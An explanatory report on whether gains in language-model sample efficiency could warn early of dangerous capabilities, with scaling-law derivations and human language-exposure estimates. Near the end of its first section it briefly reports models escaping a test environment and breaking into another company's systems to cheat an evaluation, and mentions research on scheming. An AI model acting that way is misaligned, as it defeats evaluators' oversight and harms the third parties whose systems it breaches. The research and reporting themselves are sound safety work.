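# Sample efficiency as an early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

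## What is sample efficiency, and why might it give early warning?

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how much performance a learning system gets from a given amount of data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), defines it by how much data a learner needs to work fluently in a field, and gives driving as an example. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A machine that needed 20,000 hours to drive equally well would be a thousand times less sample-efficient, no matter how fast its chips were.

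Sample efficiency matters to AI safety because language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very inefficient learners. They are trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. If someone closed much of that gap, a developer could presumably train a much more capable model with the same data and computers, and some of its new abilities might be dangerous. The suggestion is therefore that safety researchers should track efficiency itself, in the hope that it changes before test scores do.

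### Data, compute and price

Sample efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which is how much performance a training method gets from a given number of arithmetic operations. It is also different from the price of running a trained model. The three are easy to confuse, but a change that improves one can make another worse.

Rereading the same text can raise sample efficiency while lowering compute efficiency. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the rules of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training models on little text. The paper's track allows a collection of ten million words and a hundred million words of total reading, counting repeats. A model that reads a thousand-word article ten times uses a thousand words of the first allowance and ten thousand of the second. If rereading helps, the model learns more from the same article, so its sample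 efficiency rises. But the developer has paid for ten readings, so compute efficiency may well fall. Developers also often train a small model on much more text than its size calls for, because small models are cheap to run. This lowers the price per answer but worsens sample efficiency.

Papers use the word "efficiency" differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets per dollar of training, which improves with both better algorithms and cheaper chips. In its example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from hardware, and that part is not evidence that machines had become better learners.

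Researchers use effective compute to measure the combined effect of bigger computers and better methods. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a reference method. *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation, treats it as the number of operations adjusted for how much more each one achieves as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example in which three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

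An earlier version of the same framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), used effective compute to decide when a model needed full testing for dangerous abilities. A model needed this testing once its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. Anthropic said that how to measure this was an open research question.

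Sample efficiency affects effective compute only indirectly. While text is plentiful, a method that saves data at the cost of extra computation can lower effective compute. When text runs short, a developer may need the same method to make any use of a larger computer. Pilz and colleagues assume sufficient training data in their model, so it doesn't cover the second case.

### Where learning happens

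A language model learns in more than one way, and what counts as a unit of data changes along with it.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The text is counted in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Researchers usually measure the model's performance by validation loss, its average prediction error on text held out of training.

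Post-training shapes what the pretrained model can and will do, through examples, feedback or rewards. A sample here may be an expert's worked example, or a practice problem with an answer that a computer can check. Models take in information slowly when they learn from such problems by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pretraining supplies a token's worth of information for every token the model produces, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield one bit. Patel compares this with how students learn: they might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each one hundreds or thousands of times.

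In-context learning means a model learns a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For this kind of learning, a sample is one example in the prompt.

Efficiency at one of these points is weak evidence about the others. A model may learn an unfamiliar format from three examples in a prompt, but only after pretraining on trillions of tokens. Patel doubts that *training* sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. He could be right even if models have become much faster at learning within a conversation.

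Comparing methods at any stage requires a fixed reference. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses one reference method throughout and estimates how much data it would need to match a new method's result. Later sections call the ratio of that amount to the data the new method used a data multiplier.

### Jumps and dangerous abilities

A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is well above the earlier trend. Fast progress that follows the trend does not count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a fairly clear case. On three of the four measures it examined, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off rise and then a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the fourth, a coding test with few attempts and no outside tools, progress stayed linear.

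Some jumps come from how evaluators score tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares them to an athlete in training. The height she can jump grows smoothly, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain within a short period. The post does not conclude that all such jumps are illusions, because many real tasks are also hurdles. A chain of reasoning, for example, fails if any step fails. On a task with twenty steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step finishes about 12% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes about 82% of the time. For someone who wants the task done, that is a real jump, even if reliability per step improved gradually.

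A dangerous capability is one that could enable catastrophic harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or automating AI research. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. On this view, whether a skill is dangerous depends on who is using the model. For example, advice on enriching uranium is of little use to someone without centrifuges.

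*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods that evaluators currently use: automated assessments, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw harmful help out of a model) and human uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes heavy use of automated tests. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models' answers with those of PhD-level experts and tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot experiments. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI also builds simulated networks for models to attack, including a company network where the attack takes 32 steps.

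Uplift trials test more directly whether a model helps people do dangerous work, but their results can disagree. CSIS reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial in which 153 participants worked in a laboratory found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work.

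Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat testing for dangerous capabilities as itself a source of early warning, so any efficiency measure would be an alternative to a method already in use. But the tests can become too easy to measure new models precisely. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks in the set that AISI could no longer measure their abilities precisely.

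### An early view of what better data efficiency would do

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines what happens when machine learning needs less data. It assumes that more data always improves performance, but by less and less. When efficiency improves, a given level of performance takes less data, so more people and firms can reach it (the "access effect"), and a given dataset yields better performance (the "performance effect"). Machine learning also becomes workable where data is scarce or expensive, as with ancient languages that have few surviving texts, costly medical or chemical tests, and robots that break.

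The access effect could make misuse easier. Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes (faked video of real people), which would cause little disruption if each one took thousands of hours of footage. By 2020, a system could make them from as few as 32 frames. But they decline to predict that misuse would rise overall, because defenders receive the same gain. Software that finds security holes, for example, helps both attackers and companies that want to patch their products before release. They argue that the net effect depends on whether the field favours attack or defence, how readily people adopt defences, and whether attackers' or defenders' abilities grow faster as data efficiency improves. An efficiency curve doesn't measure any of these, so even a perfect measurement of data efficiency would forecast only ability, and whether that ability would lead to harm would have to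 be argued separately for each field.

They find that efficient learning would help small firms catch up only to some extent, through the access effect. A 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. In a market where only the best product wins, a method available to everyone doesn't change the ranking. Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they pass a performance threshold, and a gain might get only the leading firms past it. Small improvements can also be valuable near the top of a scale. For example, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability raises the expected number of successes before the first failure from 99 to 999.

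Pilz and colleagues applied the model to training budgets instead of data. They concluded that the developers who spend the most will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that others will follow as training gets cheaper. An efficiency gain therefore brings forward both the day one laboratory has a dangerous model and the day many groups can build one. It may also shorten the time between those two days, leaving less time to prepare defences.

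### The argument in steps

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, gave an early version of the warning argument. A developer with a new method or dataset should first train with much less compute than a frontier run, pause, and see how much the model has improved. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A better learning method shows its advantage in small experiments before anyone uses it in a large run. (Empirical.)
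2. Developers then apply the method to large runs, and the advantage survives the change of scale. (Empirical.)
3. The resulting model has abilities that earlier models lacked, including in fields where data is scarce. (Empirical.)
4. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, move last. (Partly a matter of logic, partly empirical.)
5. So a person who measures efficiency in small experiments learns of the rise before a person who waits for benchmark scores. (This follows if the rest holds.)

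Small trials almost certainly come first, because large runs are so expensive, but it is less certain that a method's advantage will be visible in them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the usual way of measuring compute savings to allow for gains that depend on scale. A small trial could make a method look unremarkable if its benefit grows with scale, or like a breakthrough if its benefit shrinks.

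*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can put better training algorithms directly into their next pretraining runs. This supports the argument that gains in sample efficiency can give early warning of dangerous capabilities, but it also makes the warning less useful, because a quick transfer to large runs leaves little time before those capabilities appear.

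The argument depends most on the step from efficiency to abilities. By definition, a more efficient method does with today's data what the old method would have needed more data to do, but that doesn't tell us which new abilities will appear. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measure such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, and note that capabilities may emerge abruptly while performance improves continuously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. The clause about scarce data matters because some of the most worrying know-how, such as hands-on laboratory technique, is thinly documented, while code is abundant.

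Evaluators can benchmark a large model only after the small experiments that precede it, but they could run the same benchmarks on the small experimental models. If those scores rose as soon as the loss fell, measuring sample efficiency would add nothing. The case for measuring it therefore depends on evidence for Hillebrandt's claim that loss improves early in training while capabilities lag.

The signal also gives useful warning only if whoever sees it would act on it, a condition the numbered steps leave out. Frontier laboratories run these experiments in private. Patel points out that competitors can extract training data from a company's public service but not its training tricks, and neither can a regulator. Some proposals therefore make the laboratories responsible for watching for the signal. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends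 that a lab pause if AI has doubled the pace of its own software progress, unless protective measures are in place.

### Six tests for a warning measure

Six tests will serve to judge efficiency measures and their rivals alike.

*Lead time* is the interval between the signal and the event, and it has to be long enough for someone to act. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will more than double during a six-month warning.

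*Missed jumps* are rises in capability that an efficiency measure doesn't signal. The measure would probably stay flat if the rise came from hiring thousands of experts to write examples, or from letting models run for longer before answering. Epoch AI links the recent acceleration to several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more computation when models answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

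A *false alarm* is a signal that occurs without a real jump, such as when a method's gains in small trials shrink in large ones. Each false alarm costs money if a developer pauses in response, and makes people trust later warnings less even if no one pauses. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer jumps but produces more false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other.

A measure that predicts general progress may not predict dangerous abilities, and even measures designed to predict them can fail. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, from the safety group Apollo Research, reports on tests of simpler skills that should develop before scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Apollo found the tests too unreliable for high-stakes use and advised testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

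*Ease of measurement* covers how hard a measure is to take and who can take it. Loss is easy to compute for anyone with access to the training run, but few people outside the laboratories have that access. In 2020 Tucker and colleagues knew of no compilation that tracked how data efficiency had changed over time. The related question of how fast compute efficiency is improving is still unsettled. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI progress could be self-reinforcing without more chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer.

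*Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is to change a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. A laboratory could make a method look better by comparing it with a weak reference, or hide a gain by choosing a strong one. It could also train a small model on text rewritten by a larger one, so that the small model appears sample-efficient even though it depends on all the data used to train the larger model. BabyLM has extra rules about such teacher models. Capability tests can also be gamed, both by laboratories and by the models being tested. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

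## How do you measure how much data a training method saves?

A data multiplier is how many times as much data an established training method needs to match a new method's performance. If the established method needs 300 million tokens to match what the new one achieved with 100 million, the new method's data multiplier is 3.

### The procedure

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give a formal version of this comparison. In steps, it goes like this:

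1. Choose a reference method, a source of training text, and a test text that neither method will train on. Tune the reference as carefully as the new method.
2. Train the reference at several data sizes. Kim and colleagues used 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.
3. Fit a curve through the losses, usually L = F + B/D^β. Here L is validation loss and D is the number of distinct training tokens. F is the floor that loss approaches as data grows without limit. B sets how much loss a shortage of data adds, and β sets how quickly that addition shrinks.
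4. Train the new method on D tokens and record its loss.
5. Use the curve to find D_ref, the amount of data at which the reference would reach that same loss.
6. Divide. The data multiplier is m = D_ref/D.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that shows the model two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens blanked out. The blanks make it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. The paper compares this method with training the same kind of model without the blanks. Both methods used strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and also discourages memorising. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and extrapolated the results of both methods to an infinitely large model so that size would not affect the comparison.

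The reference curve is L = 0.3057 + 2.249/D^0.1248, where L is the loss and D is the number of tokens in billions. It gives a loss of 3.055 at 200 million tokens, while the new method reached 2.956 with that much data. Solving the curve for D at a loss of 2.956 gives D = (2.249/(2.956 − 0.3057))^(1/0.1248) = 0.268, or 268 million tokens. The multiplier is therefore 268/200 = 1.34.

A 3% fall in loss was therefore equivalent to having 34% more data. Small errors in loss likewise produce larger errors in the data multiplier. When Kim and colleagues repeated a similar extrapolation with three random seeds, their estimates varied by up to 0.02. An error of that size here would put the multiplier anywhere from 1.26 to 1.43.

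The measurement takes little compute at this scale. Xu and colleagues report that their longest reference runs took about two hours at 200 million tokens and eight hours at 400 million, on eight H100 chips. Most of the compute goes to the many extra runs needed to tune the settings.

### Why bigger models alone save little data

Larger models learn more from the same text, so a developer might hope to close the gap with human learners by adding parameters. The standard formula for loss gives an idea of how far that could go. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models:

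L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each read once. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With the original β of 0.2849, doubling the data removes about 18% of the loss due to finite data. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained.

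The law adds the penalties together, so a bigger model can remove only one of them. Patel uses this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by only a factor of about ten. A short derivation gives the exact figure.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. The model is compute-optimal if no other split of the same C between parameters and tokens would lower the loss. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gets the same condition by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The size penalty, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the data penalty, B/D^β, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

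Now make the model infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to fill the whole sum before the loss gets any worse. If D_inf is the amount of data at which that happens, then

D/D_inf = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the limit is 1.84 raised to the power 3.51, or 8.5. It does not depend on the starting size or on A, B or E, so the law gives the same limit for a small compute-optimal model as for a frontier one.

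The original constants were wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the law. It found that Hoffmann's team had stopped their fitting program too early, and that rounding in the original paper had made the fit worse. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the 20 used for the Chinchilla model.

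The limit is 7.1 with the corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Moving each exponent up or down by its standard error of 0.02 gives limits between 6.4 and 8.0, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion. The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens.

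Most of the data saving comes from the first increases in model size. By the same formula, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal size needs 3.5 times less data, and one a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less. Patel estimates that humans need thousands to millions of times less data than models do, a far larger saving than increasing model size can give under this formula.

The calculation has an obvious weakness, because it takes a formula fitted to ordinary models and extrapolates it to infinity. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly when data is scarce and models train on it repeatedly. The formula implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers loss by the same amount at every model size, but in their runs loss fell more for larger models. Extra size can also make results worse, as when Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens with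 standard settings and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much stronger weight decay fixed that problem, and loss then kept falling as models grew. But going from 1.4 billion parameters to an extrapolated infinite model only raised the data multiplier from 2.09 to 2.29. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was already very large for its data, so this doesn't test the sevenfold limit directly, but it suggests that the benefit of increasing model size shrinks quickly.

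### From data saved to compute saved

The Chinchilla law also connects a data saving to effective compute. If a new method makes every token count as m tokens without using extra compute, then D, the number of training tokens, becomes mD in the law.

If m = 4, each token is worth four tokens in a reference run. The developer can then train a model twice as large on half as many tokens with the same compute, 6ND. Those tokens are worth twice the original number, so the result matches a reference run with twice the parameters and twice the tokens, which would have used four times as much compute. In general, an m-fold data saving that requires no extra compute has the same effect as m times more compute.

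Most methods that save data use more compute. If a new method needs k times as many operations for each parameter and token, the same compute allows only 1/k as much training, and the net gain is m/k. The blanking method has to process two versions of each passage, so k is probably close to 2. Its m of 1.34 then gives a net gain of 0.67, and a developer with plenty of text would do better without it. Enlarging a compute-optimal model tenfold gives a net gain of only 0.35, because it cuts the data needed by a factor of 3.5 but takes ten times as much compute per token.

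The m/k rule assumes that m is the same at every scale and that the extra tokens the reference needs are available. Once good text runs out, the second assumption fails, and anyone tracking only effective compute would record a useful method as a step backwards.

### What rereading buys

The simplest way to use compute in place of data is to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass through the text is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measures how much extra epochs help, using more than 400 trained models. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained on 178 billion different tokens for one epoch.

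They summarised the results in a formula for effective data. If a developer has U distinct tokens and rereads them R times after the first pass, the training is worth

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens, where 15 is a constant they fitted. The table divides that figure by U to give a data multiplier, with a single pass as the reference. Here k is just the number of passes.

| Total passes | Data multiplier (m) | Net compute gain (m/k) |
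|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

By this measure, four passes over the same text waste almost no compute, while forty waste most of it. But the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that an extra pass never does harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares many of its repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those did worse than the single pass. Replaying each chunk of text several times in a row also gave much worse results than spreading the same number of repeats across training.

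The benefit of training on the same data repeatedly also depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues could use larger models and more passes over the data once they raised weight decay to about 30 times the usual value.

### Compute replaces data only up to a point

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extend the Chinchilla law to cover any text that a developer derives from an existing collection. They studied rereading, and also paraphrases written by another language model. Their "compute-data" scaling law is

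L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The Greek letter η (eta) is the value of a derived token, from 0 for worthless to 1 for as good as fresh. As the developer adds derived text, η falls:

η = (S/r) × (1 − e^(−r/S)), where r = D′/D

Derived text never counts for more than S times the original collection, however much the developer adds. For rereading, this is the 2023 formula with S in place of the constant 15.

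S now changes with the size of the run. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that, for rereading, S is proportional to (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants put the ceiling, S, at about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter one. Rereading can therefore make the small model's text worth at most about 15 times as many fresh tokens, and the larger model's at most about 5 times as many. Paraphrasing starts out better than rereading, but its benefit declines faster. It beat rereading for models below about 50 million parameters and lost to it above about 190 million.

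A developer can use the law to tell whether compute, data or model size is limiting a training run. If adding derived text still lowers the loss, the run is short of compute. Once adding derived text no longer lowers the loss, only fresh text helps. If fresh text stops helping too, the model is too small.

Extending the law to large models is riskier. Qin and colleagues estimate that the familiar advice to train on the data four times suits models of about 3 billion parameters at ordinary data budgets, and that larger models should use fewer passes. But 3 billion parameters is five times the size of their largest model. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the loss of the others, the typical error was about 8%, which they regard as a clean transfer. That error is large for forecasting a multiplier, because the blanking method's whole advantage came from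 a 3% fall in loss.

Chai and Xiong dispute part of the pattern: they found that repeating data was more worthwhile with more training tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh data. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. Chai and Xiong compared runs that repeated data directly with measured single-pass runs, while Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a token from a fitted formula. When Chai and Xiong used a fitted formula on their own runs, the trend vanished, because small errors in loss turned into large errors in the estimated amount of data. Their direct comparisons are therefore more believable, at least for the models of up to 361 million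 parameters that they compared this way.

Both teams still find that each extra pass over the same data helps less than the one before. A developer who already trains on all its data several times has little to gain from more passes, and a much larger multiplier would have to come from a different way of learning.

### Why one method can have several multipliers

A weak reference makes any new method look good. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanked-out tokens, overtake ordinary next-word predictors when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with the usual weight decay. On 100 million tokens, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. When they gave both models strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to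 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. Diffusion losses are calculated in a way that makes them slightly too high, so this doesn't show that the ordinary model is better, but diffusion's large advantage was gone. Rereading can also make a comparison misleading. By the 2023 formula, a new method that reads its text four times would beat a single-pass reference by a factor of 3.7 even if it contained no new idea.

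The multiplier also depends on the formula used for the reference curve. Xu and colleagues ran the 200-million-token calculation with four formulas and got multipliers from 1.06 to 1.47. They prefer 1.34 because its formula best predicted losses they had kept out of the fit.

Fitted curves disagree more the further they are extrapolated beyond the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it was used to predict. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curve, then extended them to 300 times the largest training run. Depending on the set, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed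 to reach a given loss. Measuring a multiplier within the range of the reference runs avoids most of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues report a multiplier of 5.17 for their best recipe when they extrapolate to infinitely many infinitely large models, and 3.75 for the best combination of models they trained.

Scale can change the true multiplier as well as the estimate. If two methods have the same floor F and the same exponent β, the multiplier is (B_ref/B_new)^(1/β) at every data size. Kim and colleagues found exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all their recipes, and concluded that their savings would probably persist with more data. But each curve was fitted to four data sizes, and even a small difference in exponents can change the multiplier substantially as data grows. If the reference had an exponent of 0.24 and the new method 0.26, a thousandfold increase in data would raise the multiplier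 by 78%.

The benefit of a training method also depends on model size. The blanking method lowered loss by about 0.006 in a 72-million-parameter model and by about 0.03 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The multiplier also depends on the test. On general web text, the best figure from Kim and colleagues was 5.17. They also gave an existing model further training in mathematics, and report a 17.5-fold saving there. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and used together averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Part of that saving came from training with smaller batches, which raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

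Benchmark scores are a poor basis for a multiplier when models are this small. The blanking method raised one model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, but guessing gets 50%.

Finally, a gain from better text can be mistaken for a gain from a better method. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing code into English text helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. That counts as doubling data efficiency only if the code isn't counted as data. Paraphrasing raises the same problem. Qin and colleagues don't count the computation their paraphrasing model used, and D also excludes the tokens that model was trained on.

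A researcher can separate the two effects by changing only the method in one comparison and only the text in another. Only the first comparison shows whether machines are becoming better learners. If Patel is right that recent progress has come mostly from more and better data, the multiplier from the first comparison should have stayed close to 1 while the multiplier from the second rose.

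## How much data does a person learn from?

To compare a training method with a human learner, we have to estimate how much data a person gets. Language is the easiest part of that data to count.

### Words heard and read

Much of the evidence on young children comes from small recorders worn in a pocket. Around Denver, 329 English-speaking families used them between 2006 and 2009 to record whole days of their children's lives, at ages from two months to four years. Software estimated how many words adults spoke near the child. After the first few months, the average was about 12,600 words in a twelve-hour day, and it hardly changed as the children grew. The count includes speech the child only overheard, but not television or other children's speech.

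*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) rounds the result to 13,000 words a day, or 19 million words in the first four years. The organisers of BabyLM used the same recordings to set the contest's upper limit of 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and the limit was rounded up from the top of that range. The estimate comes from recordings that stop at age four, before most children can read.

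The number of words adults say around a child varies widely from child to child. *Growing Up in a Digital World* used the same kind of recorder with 84 two-year-olds and counted an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. If every day were like the recorded ones, that range would be 1.5 to 12.6 million words a year.

Estimates for adults vary just as widely. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) estimates 142 million words over 18 years, assuming 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, or 32 million, assuming 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) also counts reading. Its soft upper bound on speech is a million words a month, or about 200 million by age 20, and reading two or three books a week could bring the total to 400 million. Its lower bound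 is 30 million, for someone who grew up with little speech around them and doesn't read.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads 200 million tokens by adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour. The 200 million is really a count of words, because 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. The difference hardly matters compared with the size of a training corpus.

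### How little speech is enough

The Tsimane, forager-farmers in lowland Bolivia, talk to their small children much less than the Denver families did. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) used observers who visited clusters of households in six villages and noted every half hour what each person was doing. From almost 44,000 direct observations, the paper estimates that people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking one-on-one to a child under four. *Cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* cites later estimates as low as half a minute. One minute an hour for twelve hours a day, at an assumed 150 words a minute, would give a child about 660,000 words of directed speech a year.

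These children also overhear speech. Cristia and colleagues summarise earlier recordings in which Mayan one-year-olds in Mexico heard 55 utterances addressed to them for every 220 they overheard, while one-year-olds in Chicago heard 605 for every 341. Other children produced 60% of the sentences around the Mayan one-year-olds, and a recorder that counts only adult words would miss them all. Reading adds little for most Tsimane, since about 18% of adults are literate, according to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*.

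More speech seems to help. Cristia and colleagues cite several studies in which children who heard more speech directed at them had larger vocabularies. But Tsimane children still learn Tsimane, and Frank points out that a child with far less language than average can learn the rules of a new board game. A hundred million words is roughly what a child gets in a talkative, literate society, and people can learn from much less.

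### The ratio to a training corpus

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a child's 100 million words with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists more recent open models trained on up to 40 trillion tokens. Many companies keep the figure secret, but Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

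At three quarters of a word per token, 100 million words is about 133 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on about 110,000 times as much text as a 13-year-old has heard, and a model trained on 40 trillion tokens had 300,000 times as much. Using Patel's figure of 200 million words for an adult, the second ratio falls to 150,000. Patel's ratio of nearly a million holds only if the training corpus is near the top of his range.

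Other published ratios differ mostly because they refer to different models. In 2023 Warstadt and colleagues wrote that models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data than children. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) put the ratio at a hundred thousand to a million. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 5 million words a year, that is 460 billion words, about the scale of the training data for GPT-3, released in 2020. At the same rate, 40 trillion tokens would take six million years.

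None of these ratios is a data multiplier, because the person and the model don't end up with the same abilities. A frontier model has read about more laws, diseases and programming languages than any one person has, so some of its data taught it things that no one person knows. Frank adds that researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of support, and give models hard ones. The ratio compares how much data each learner received, which may be far more than that learner needed for the skills they share.

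### Adding the senses

Children learn from what they see as well as from words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented a calculation in which a young child receives more data than a language model, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* goes through it. A child has about 2 million optic nerve fibres. If each carries 10 bytes a second for the 16,000 hours that a child is awake before the age of four, the total is 1,150 terabytes. A training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model. Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

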